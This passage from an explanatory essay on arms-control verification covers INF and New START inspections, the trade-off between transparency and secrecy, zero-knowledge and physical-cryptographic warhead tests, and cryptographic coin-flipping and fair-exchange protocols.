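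A more serious limitation was that inspectors could visit only listed sites. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspections, said the system was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, which the treaty banned. None of the 1988 inspections had found them. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before signing the treaty.

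By the end of May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, with each side's inspectors watching the other's work. American crews burned out rocket motors on test stands and cut up cruise missiles. Soviet crews blew up many of their missiles and destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them. Each side could keep its nuclear warheads and adapt them for other weapons.

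The schedule also kept either side from gaining much by finishing last. From the 29th month, neither side could keep launchers for intermediate-range missiles carrying more than 171 warheads in total. The Soviet Union could therefore keep launchers for 57 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each, while an American Pershing II carried one.

### At the factory gates

Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, was the hardest place to check. Its missile factory had assembled SS-20s and still assembled SS-25s, longer-range missiles that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles were physically similar, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres.

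Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory, patrolled its fence and checked the traffic coming out, but they could not go inside. Eight times a year they could choose a missile canister and have it opened. If the factory shipped 80 missiles a year, inspectors would have had a 10 percent chance of finding a single SS-20 hidden among them. If ten were hidden, the chance of finding at least one would have been 67 percent, so the openings were a better deterrent to regular production than to a single shipment.

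The United States also installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure a missile's second stage inside its canister. On 1 March 1990 a missile left the factory by rail before Soviet officials had accepted the machine as ready. The Americans asked to scan the missile and the Soviets refused, so the railcar stood in the American compound for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets sent it on without a scan, followed by two more unscanned missiles.

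Secretary of State James Baker protested to Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, and after five days they agreed on changes to the procedures. The scanner was working by the end of the month. Meanwhile, the inspectors had opened the first canister and measured the other two railcars by hand. These cruder checks gave the Americans some assurance about the missiles while the two sides argued about the scanner.

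Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made Pershing II rocket motors until 1987. They had less to learn there, because the United States assembled no permitted missile that resembled a banned one. Harahan explains that Washington opened the plant for reciprocity. Treatment at one site influenced treatment at the other, and the American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Magna to hear how the Soviet inspectors were doing.

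### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to verify it. The Reagan administration doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk, carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes (1987) argued that estimates had generally been too high and that the Soviet Union had kept to the limits.

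The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. This requires access to the test site, so in 1988 the two governments ran a trial, the Joint Verification Experiment. Each side took its own equipment to the other's site and measured one explosion there, which the host also measured. The explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August and near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Thirty-four American technicians were at work at the Soviet site by June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*.

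The White House said the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The experiment also gave seismologists a Soviet explosion measured at close range, which they could use to calibrate distant instruments. If a seismic estimate of 150 kilotons could be wrong by a factor of two, the true yield could be anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. Seismologists expected calibration of the Soviet site to reduce the error to a factor of about 1.3, which would narrow the range to between 115 and 195 kilotons. However, they could not determine the size of every earlier test from one explosion, because the rock varied within the site.

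The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the project with making ratification possible in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought personal contact with American scientists mattered more than the measurements.

### Counting weapons that both sides keep

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited long-range weapons without banning them, so inspectors had to count them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* puts START I's quota at 28 short-notice inspections a year. The treaty also banned most encryption of missile-test signals and required each side to hand over its recordings of them. This let the United States complain about missing signals without revealing which ones it could intercept, which it could not do under SALT II.

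START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The system for checking these limits had several connected parts:

- Twice a year, the two sides exchanged detailed data on their weapons and where they kept them.
- Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a kind of serial number that inspectors could compare with the data.
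- Between exchanges, each side notified the other of changes, such as a bomber spending more than 24 hours outside its home country.
- Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites.
- The two sides shared telemetry from up to five missile launches a year.

The data made each inspection more informative, because a missile with the wrong identifier or in the wrong place would cast doubt on the whole declaration. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. If a side had secretly overloaded a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with about 10 percent if it had overloaded only 1 percent. The inspections were therefore more likely to catch large violations, the kind that could bring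 a military advantage.

In the treaty's first year, each side used all 18 inspections it was allowed, and the two exchanged about 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*. By April 2022 they had exchanged 23,609, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reported. They made 328 inspections before the visits stopped in March 2020, about as many as the two sides' full quotas would allow over nine years.

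### Access as a penalty

In 2011, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said of the inspections, "We are keeping par with each other," according to the Arms Control Association. Equal access also helps with enforcement, because a side that loses access can deny it in return. This penalty is milder than leaving the treaty, which Washington was unwilling to do over Krasnoyarsk. A refused visit is also obvious at once, so the side that was refused does not need to prove it.

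The earlier condition for cooperation shows when the threat works. Suppose that seeing the other side's sites is worth v per round and being seen costs c. Mutual access then gives each side v − c, and mutual refusal gives 0. A side that refuses visits but still makes them gets v until the other responds. If the response comes after one round and is permanent, access lasts only if

δ ≥ c/v.

If a side gains twice as much from inspecting as it loses from being inspected (v = 2c), a discount factor δ of 1/2 is enough to preserve access. If c rises above v, the side would rather have no inspections at all. Withdrawing access then doesn't penalize it, so no amount of patience will preserve access.

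### The 9M729 and the end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ended in 2001, after 13 years. After that, the two sides again depended on their own satellites and sensors.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. It repeated the charge in annual reports through 2017, as Russia Matters recounts, and late that year it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. American officials later said Russia had tested it well beyond that distance from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the longer tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant for use on land. Together the two kinds of test would have given Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

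In January 2019 Russia put the missile's launch canister on display for foreign military officers. The Americans stayed away, saying that a static display could not show how far the missile flew. Russia in turn argued that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, and, as with Krasnoyarsk, no judge could decide between the two sides.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) reports that the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty lapsed six months later. Even if the old inspections had continued, they might not have settled the dispute, which was about the range of a new missile. The inspections covered listed sites and compared missiles with known dimensions.

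### How New START's inspections ended

The two sides halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They continued to exchange data and notifications, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

In August 2022, Russia barred American inspectors from its sites. It argued that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms, which Washington denied. In November it postponed a meeting of the New START treaty's commission. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts. In February Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that Washington wanted to inspect bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but it stopped sending the data and notifications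 the treaty required.

The United States responded in kind, withholding its own data, most notifications and telemetry, and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. It continued to give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the State Department (2023). These measures did not restore the inspections. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Russia had last given notice of an inspection in 2020, so the visa ban removed an option Russia had not been using. In the terms above, the war had probably raised Russia's c, the harm from being seen, above v.

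In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the State Department said it could not certify Russian compliance. American officials thought Russia was close to the warhead limit and might have gone slightly over it for part of 2024. Inspections and data exchanges might have removed some of that doubt.

### Limits and talks since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep to the numerical limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Moscow said it had never received an answer.

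News reports in February described an informal agreement to stay within the limits for six months while talks began, but Washington denied it. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) found no sign by late September that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers.

The two governments also disagree about who should take part in a new treaty. The United States wants to include China, which refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia says that if China joins, Britain and France should too. RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reports that in November the American ambassador to NATO said a treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state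 outlet Sputnik, quotes a military analyst, who does not speak for the government, as saying that Moscow is ready to negotiate a treaty that would restore mutual inspections.

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no limits and provided for no inspections. The Arms Control Association noted that the three countries, with Britain and France, had been holding such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

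### Did verification fail?

Verification worked less well in the INF case. Inspections ended 18 years before the treaty did, and the United States was slow to publish evidence that might have revealed its intelligence sources. But it had detected Russia's missile and raised its concerns with Russia by 2013, about six years before the treaty ended. Russia evidently valued the missile more than the treaty. The United States also had a reason to leave, because the ban did not apply to China, which was building the same kind of missile.

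The New START inspections worked until the pandemic interrupted them. They ended for political reasons, not because of anything the inspectors had found. Russia refused to resume them while the United States was arming Ukraine against it. Inspections can show each side that the other is keeping a bargain, but only as long as the host consents to them.

The apparent restraint since February may mean that neither government wants more deployed weapons, in which case the limits did little to restrain either of them. But some increases would be hard to see from outside. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, point out that an American submarine could return to port and leave with more warheads without the Russians knowing. Under New START, Russian inspectors could have asked to see inside one of its missiles.

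## Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Putin's objection to American inspections of bases under Ukrainian attack reflects the trade-off between transparency and security, in which inspections that verify compliance can also expose military secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of what inspectors might learn is the main reason rivals rarely limit their weapons.

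### What inspections must show and hide

In Coe and Vaynman's model, B can secretly try to build a new weapon. A can respond with war or an arms build-up, or it can offer B concessions in return for restraint. Each attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability τ. A deal without inspections can work if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

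S is the total that the deal saves the two sides by avoiding war or an arms race, and G is how much better off B would be if it were armed than if it were punished. The left-hand side is the most A can offer for restraint, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by trying to arm. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from trying to arm.

Suppose S is 1, G is 4, k is 0.1, λ is 20 percent and δ is 0.9. Then A needs at least a 61 percent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If each attempt had only a 10 percent chance of success, 21 percent would be enough. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

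If A's satellites and spies cannot meet the requirement, B has to admit inspectors, which raises τ. The security requirement is that the inspectors must not learn so much about B's defences that A would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Suppose the minimum stays at 61 percent and A would be tempted to attack once inspections raised τ above 75 percent. Any level between 61 and 75 percent would then support a deal, but no level would if the temptation began at 50 percent.

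When inspections reveal nothing except compliance, the two sides in the model can always make a deal, however quickly B could arm. B admits enough inspectors for A to notice any attempt to arm at once, so A is no worse off than without a deal. This result differs from the breakout condition, under which no amount of patience is enough once q reaches 1/2, because B in the model can arm just as fast without a deal and makes little progress in any one round. If A had to give up weapons or research to keep the deal, and B could gain a decisive lead in one round, cheating could leave A weaker than having no deal, and even perfect monitoring might not be enough.

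### Iraq, battleships and missiles

A host may refuse an inspection to hide something illegal or to protect ordinary secrets. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office guarded him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

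The great powers faced the same problem between the world wars. They limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard where spies and journalists could see it. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, since a state could quickly call up conscripts or switch an aircraft factory from airliners to bombers. Britain opposed inspections. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that they might reveal stocks of war material that had fallen "to a dangerously low level". That would have given France reason to doubt the British guarantee it relied on against German attack.

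During the first talks on the INF Treaty, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. It later decided it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. The narrower inspections in the final treaty exposed less. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

The INF case is less clear-cut than the other two because Soviet views of the danger changed along with Soviet politics. Coe and Vaynman infer a mild trade-off from records of what negotiators feared, not just from the fact that a deal followed, but those fears depended partly on how hostile each side thought the other was. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important,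 but we can't tell from this figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

In principle, a neutral verifier would remove the trade-off, because it could inspect everything and report only whether the host had complied. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to do this, but the CIA infiltrated their teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. An outside verifier is useful only if it reports honestly and keeps each side's secrets from the other.

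### When military and civilian uses look alike

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended their comparison of missiles and biotechnology to 24 kinds of military technology. For each one, they asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also asked how widely armed forces and businesses use it, because inspectors of a widely used technology will see many things the treaty does not cover.

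| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for a deal | Warships: deals are possible with little or no inspection |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: deals need close inspection, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no deals |

A state can let inspectors into a nuclear reactor without exposing the rest of its armed forces, even though the reactor could serve either a power company or a bomb programme. Letting them into every computer network capable of launching a cyber attack would reveal most of the state's secrets. AI probably poses the same problem as cyber weapons, since armies and businesses use much of the same hardware and software.

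### Is secrecy the main obstacle?

Some critics think arms control usually fails for simpler reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It adds that the US government is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps observing agreements that its opponents have abandoned.

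The second complaint is serious for any theory based on monitoring, since detection deters little without a response. The Krasnoyarsk case only partly supports it. Washington never declared a material breach, but it did hold back a treaty that Moscow wanted.

Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that governments now have much momentum towards arms control, even before they face the problem of balancing inspection with security. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

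The trade-off seems to explain which weapons rivals limit and what inspections they allow better than it explains when they start to want a deal. Engineers can make inspections safer by building better instruments, but this can't make a government want inspections.

### A device that answers only pass or fail

Nuclear warheads are hard to inspect because the measurements that would prove a warhead is real would also reveal its design. Past treaties avoided this problem by counting missiles, bombers and the warheads on them, so either side could put the warheads it removed into storage.

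A treaty that required the two sides to destroy warheads would have to guard against a state scrapping fakes and keeping the real weapons. A fake might contain a cheaper grade of plutonium in the same shape as the weapons-grade original, or the right materials in a shape that would not explode. But inspectors cannot simply look inside the warheads. A working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2010) pointed out that unrestricted access would reveal national secrets and breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop knowledge of bomb design from spreading.

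The usual answer is an information barrier, a device that measures the object, compares the result with agreed criteria and displays only "pass" or "fail". Some barriers check for attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides already accept as real.

Each side has a different reason to distrust such a device. The host needs to check that it does not store or transmit secret measurements (certification), while the inspector needs to check that the host has not rigged it to pass a box of scrap metal (authentication). Either check is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to handle the device. Even a neutral manufacturer that both sides trusted could not easily prove that nobody had tampered with it. The same difficulty arises in proposals for data centres that rival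 governments would both trust.

One remedy is for both sides to build the device together. Britain and Norway began doing this in 2007, using radioactive cobalt-60 in place of weapons material. They also ran related exercises with two invented countries, nuclear-armed "Torland" and non-nuclear "Luvania". Norway played Torland first, while British inspectors from Luvania monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon, and in 2010 the two swapped roles. The UK government wrote that verification would succeed only if both parties fully trusted the barrier. But Britain and Norway are allies, so their project is weak evidence that rivals could reach that level of trust.

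Another remedy is to make several copies of the measuring device. The host checks all of them, and then the inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead and takes others home to dismantle. The host keeps the one that was used, since it may contain secret data.

Suppose there are ten copies and the inspector takes three home. If the host rigs all ten, the inspector will find the rigging. If the host rigs one, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspector will use it. The host does best by rigging two, which gives it about a 13 percent chance of getting a rigged copy used without being caught. If the inspector's laboratory overlooked half of the rigged copies it examined, the host's best chance would rise to about 23 percent. A flaw that no laboratory could find would defeat the method.

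Simple electronics leave fewer places to hide such a flaw. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a prototype barrier built around a small single-board computer, with as few components as possible. Its designers meant it as a cheap platform for comparing methods, not as equipment for inspecting real warheads. Using old chips also reduces the risk, because a manufacturer in the 1970s had little reason to hide a function for spying on future warhead inspections.

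Even so, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) says it may never be possible to prove that an electronic barrier has no hidden functions. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to avoid recording the secret at all.

### Bubbles that add up to a known number

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers introduced the idea in the 1980s for digital messages (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). Glaser, Barak and Goldston adapted it to physical objects in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, and *Nature* published their method in 2014.

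The method uses tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets. When a neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble, so the number of bubbles records how many neutrons arrived. The tubes contain no electronics. To compare a test item with a reference warhead, the two sides would proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a total, say 1,000 bubbles, which is what each tube would show after a full exposure with nothing in front of it.
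2. The host, working alone, calculates how many bubbles each tube would gain behind a real warhead and adds the rest in advance. A tube that would gain 300 behind a dense part starts with 700, and one that would gain 800 behind a thin part starts with 200.
3. The host presents two such sets of tubes, covered so that the inspector cannot see the bubbles.
4. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test item.
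5. Both objects receive the same dose of neutrons, and the inspector counts the bubbles.

If the two objects match, every tube ends up with about 1,000 bubbles. The inspector already knew this number, so he or she learns nothing about the design. The counts will vary by about 32 either way, the square root of 1,000. This scatter doesn't depend on the object, because the bubbles added in advance vary in the same random way as those from the measurement.

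Suppose the test item is a fake whose dense part lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles instead of 300. The tube behind it would end with 1,100 bubbles, which would happen by chance about once in 600 readings. The host could prepare one set of tubes to suit the fake, but the inspector might put that set behind the reference warhead. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

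Glaser and colleagues simulated the method on an unclassified test object with tungsten rings and on a fake with lead rings instead. They set the test to wrongly reject 5 percent of genuine objects. With 60 to 65 tubes, it passed less than 1 percent of the fakes.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method in a laboratory. Their stand-in for a warhead was an arrangement of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven tubes behind it. They combined ten exposures to reach 1,191 bubbles per tube.

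| Object under the hood | Chance that a genuine object would deviate this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

If the two sides had agreed to accept false alarms 5 percent of the time, the test would have caught all four fakes. At 1 percent, the last fake would have passed. More exposures would make it less likely that a fake passes.

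The method can also check several items together. Suppose a host presents nine fakes and one genuine reference warhead, with nine sets of tubes prepared for the fakes and one for the reference. There is a 10 percent chance that the inspector happens to pair every item with tubes prepared for it. If a wrongly paired item passes 10 percent of the time, the host's chance of escaping detection is 19 percent. A second independent round would cut this to about 4 percent.

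The experiment used no nuclear material and viewed the objects from only one angle. Fast neutrons also distinguish poorly between isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses, so a carefully chosen substitute might pass. *Zero-Knowledge Differential Isotopic Comparison of Special Nuclear Materials* (Glaser, Philippe and d'Errico, 2016) addresses this weakness, using similar tubes to distinguish nuclear materials of identical shape.

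### Scrambling the measurement with a foil

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a different approach that identifies isotopes directly. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own energies. The inspector shines a beam of high-energy photons through the warhead and onto a foil that contains the same isotopes. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer photons of the matching energies reach the foil. The foil absorbs some of the photons that do reach it and re-emits them into detectors, which are shielded from the warhead.

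The host chooses the foil's thickness and keeps it secret. A given reading could come from a thick warhead with a thick foil or from a thin warhead with a thin one, so it does not reveal how much material the warhead contains. But with the same foil, a real warhead of the same type should give the same reading as the reference. Measuring both from several random angles makes it harder to pass off a fake that has the right materials in the wrong shape.

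In simulations with a model of a Soviet warhead, a pair of 21-second measurements detected standard fakes more than 99.9 percent of the time, according to MIT News' *A novel approach to a longstanding challenge in nuclear arms control*. Kemp said that passing off a fake would be harder than building a replacement weapon from scratch.

Vavrek and colleagues then tested the method on plates of depleted uranium and on fakes containing lead. Each object took about an hour to measure. Readings for the all-lead fakes differed from the reference by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and those for a fake with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. Readings for a genuine object differed by 1.7. An alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations would have classified all of them correctly, but a threshold of 5, chosen to make false alarms extremely rare, would have missed the half-lead fake.

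Real warheads are thicker and would take much longer to measure with the same equipment. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check a uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle. The hardest plutonium design they considered would take about five hours.

This method reveals somewhat more than the bubble tubes do, because the inspector sees the scrambled measurements. The inspector might work out the amount of material by comparing readings at several energies. The host can prevent this by adding plates of unknown thickness to the warhead, so the inspector can calculate only an upper limit. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, later showed experimentally that a neutron beam could detect changes in both isotopes and shape.

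### Where the reference warhead comes from

Both methods show only that two objects are alike. If the reference warhead is an empty container, every other empty container will pass. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the bubble method in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* and saw no way to do without a warhead that the inspector already accepts as real.

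Under the leading proposal, an inspector makes a surprise visit, chooses a missile on active duty at random, and takes a warhead from it. The government relies on those missiles to deter attack, so it has a strong reason to arm them with real warheads. Inspectors could take warheads from several missiles and compare them. If all of them matched, either all would be real or the government would have put identical fakes on missiles it depends on.

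This is a good argument for a state that expects to need its missiles, but inspectors would need access to the missiles, and the United States and Russia no longer admit each other's inspectors. After choosing a reference warhead, the two sides would also have to guard it jointly, because the bubble method uses it at every later inspection. The foil method can reuse an earlier reading of the reference, but the two sides then have to guard the foil.

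Marleau and colleagues also worried that a test could go wrong and reveal an honest host's secrets. In the bubble method, those secrets stay hidden only if the objects match and the neutron exposure is exactly right. If the warhead sits slightly out of position, its edges begin to show in the counts. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees all the bubbles that the host added in advance and can work out an image of the warhead from them. The risk of revealing secrets may discourage cheating, but it also gives an honest host a reason to refuse the test. Mixing up the tubes before anyone counts the bubbles might help, because it would hide where in the warhead a mismatch occurred.

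Repeating a test is also slow, since each warhead measurement may take tens of minutes to hours, whereas a computer can repeat a digital proof many times in seconds. These questions remained open after *Nature* published the method. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2023 proposal to analyse encrypted measurements, found that nobody had yet fully worked out an optimal protocol.

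### Warheads that nobody declared

Persbo and Bjorningstad ask how an inspector could be certain that a state has declared all its warheads and is not secretly making more. None of these instruments can provide that certainty. If a state declares 1,000 warheads and hides another 50, a perfect test of the 1,000 would not detect the other 50. Satellites are unlikely to find a hidden warhead because it is small enough to store in an ordinary building. Inspectors could search suspicious sites, but the trade-off between verification and secrecy would be most severe there, because the host would have to open places that contain many other secrets.

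Hidden warheads matter more when each side is allowed fewer weapons. Fifty hidden warheads would add about 3 percent to an arsenal of 1,500 but 50 percent to an arsenal of 100. If both sides had promised to keep none, the side with 50 would be the only nuclear power. Warhead tests could therefore support a treaty that reduces large arsenals long before they could support one that abolishes nuclear weapons.

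## What cryptography can do for two parties who distrust each other

The inspection lottery that Aumann's team described works only if neither side sees the other's number before choosing its own. Two delegations in the same room could write their numbers down and turn the papers over together. Governments that exchange messages at a distance can't do this, because one message always arrives first and its recipient can then choose a number in response.

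### Sealing a choice

A cryptographic commitment solves this problem. It is a digital value that hides its content until its author opens it, and the author can't change the content before then. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long. Anyone can compute the string from the message, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the message from the string or to find two messages that produce the same string.

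To play the lottery, A chooses a number from 1 to 4, appends a long random number and sends B the hash of the result. After B sends its own number openly, A reveals both of its numbers and B recomputes the hash. If the hashes match, A chose its number before seeing B's. Without the random number, B could hash each of the four possible choices and see which one matched. If the random number is 128 bits long, B has more than 10³⁸ combinations to try.

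A government could seal a list of its missile sites in the same way, with a separate hash for each site. Its rival would pick entries at random, and the government would reveal only those. The government could not change an entry after learning which ones the rival had picked, and the other entries would stay secret.

### A coin toss by telephone

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and must decide who gets the car. Alice picks a whole number, applies a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) and sends Bob the result. Bob guesses whether her number is even or odd, and then she reveals it. If he is right, he gets the car. Bob can't do better than chance, and Alice can't switch numbers after hearing his guess.

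In Blum's protocol for flipping a coin by telephone, Alice and Bob can each tell at every step whether the other has cheated. But Alice learns the result before Bob does, and if she dislikes it, she can stop replying and claim that his guess never arrived. Blum proposed having a judge force them to finish.

Suppose there is no judge, and Bob settles the matter by tossing a coin of his own if Alice stops responding. Alice wins the first toss half the time. When she loses, she stops responding and wins Bob's toss half the time, which raises her overall chance of winning from 1/2 to 3/4.

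One remedy is to treat quitting as losing. In an inspection lottery, the inspection would go ahead if the host stopped replying. This works when everyone knows which result the quitter wanted, although an honest host would lose the toss if its connection broke. The rule is less useful if the toss decides which of two sites the inspectors visit and only the host knows where it has hidden something, because the host might prefer whichever site is set as the penalty.

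### Why some bias always remains

Cleve's *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) showed that no two-party protocol with a fixed number of rounds can remove this bias if the honest side must always end up with a result. In a protocol of r rounds, where each side sends one message per round, a cheater can shift the honest side's result by at least 1/(8r + 2). Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the cheater sends only the messages the protocol calls for and chooses when to stop.

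This is because each side needs a fallback result at every point, in case the other quits. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent, so they agree half the time. After the last message, they always agree. Agreement therefore rises by 50 percentage points over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by at least the average amount. Around that message, one side knows something about the result that the other's fallback doesn't yet reflect, and it can quit if it dislikes what it sees.

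More rounds reduce the bias. If the two sides repeat Blum's toss and take the majority result, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as many rounds. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2015; first presented in 2009) gives a protocol whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/r, which matches Cleve's limit except for a constant factor.

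Their method hides when the result appears. In a simplified version, the two sides begin with a joint calculation that picks a secret round at random and gives each side half of the information it needs in every round. In each round, they exchange the missing halves, and each side learns one bit. Before the secret round, these bits are random and unrelated. From that round on, both sides see the same bit, which is the real result. If one side quits, the other uses the last bit it saw.

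A cheat gains only by quitting in the secret round, which it can't identify. The bits before that round are meaningless, and after it the other side already has the result. A cheat that quits at the first unwelcome bit wins about 55 percent of the time in a ten-round protocol and 50.5 percent in a hundred-round one.

| Rounds | Bias that no protocol can avoid | Largest bias in the simplified version |
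|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.05 |

Moran and colleagues roughly halved the bias in the last column by also randomizing which side learns the result first.

A bias this small hardly matters to an inspector. If an inspection takes place only when two tosses both come up heads, it should happen 25 percent of the time. With 100 rounds per toss, a cheating host could lower that to 24.5 percent at best, and it could avoid far more inspections by refusing to let the inspectors in.

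### Fair exchange

Two sides often want to swap items, such as signatures on a treaty or lists of weapons. The exchange is fair if each gets what the other promised or neither does. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give the example of two strangers who want to reveal their identities to each other at the same moment. Whoever sends a digital identity card first may get nothing back.

No fixed sequence of messages can stop one side from getting what it wants and withholding what it owes. Neither side has what it wants before the exchange, and both do at the end, so some message must be the first to give one side everything it needs. Suppose A sends that message to B. A learns nothing by sending it, so A still lacks part of what it wants, and B can stop there. If the rules tell both sides to send at once, a cheat can wait for the other's message.

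Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that two parties can't sign a contract fairly by such a procedure without a third party, and Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner published a more general proof in 1999. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that fair exchange is impossible even when messages arrive on time, unless everyone trusts one participant in advance.

Commitments don't remove the difficulty. If two governments seal their weapons lists before swapping them, neither can alter its list after reading the other's, but one must still open its list first, and the other can then refuse to follow. A hidden round doesn't help with signatures. It works for a coin toss because a false result looks like the real one, but anyone can check a signature, so a cheat would recognize the real one at once and quit.

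### Partial escapes

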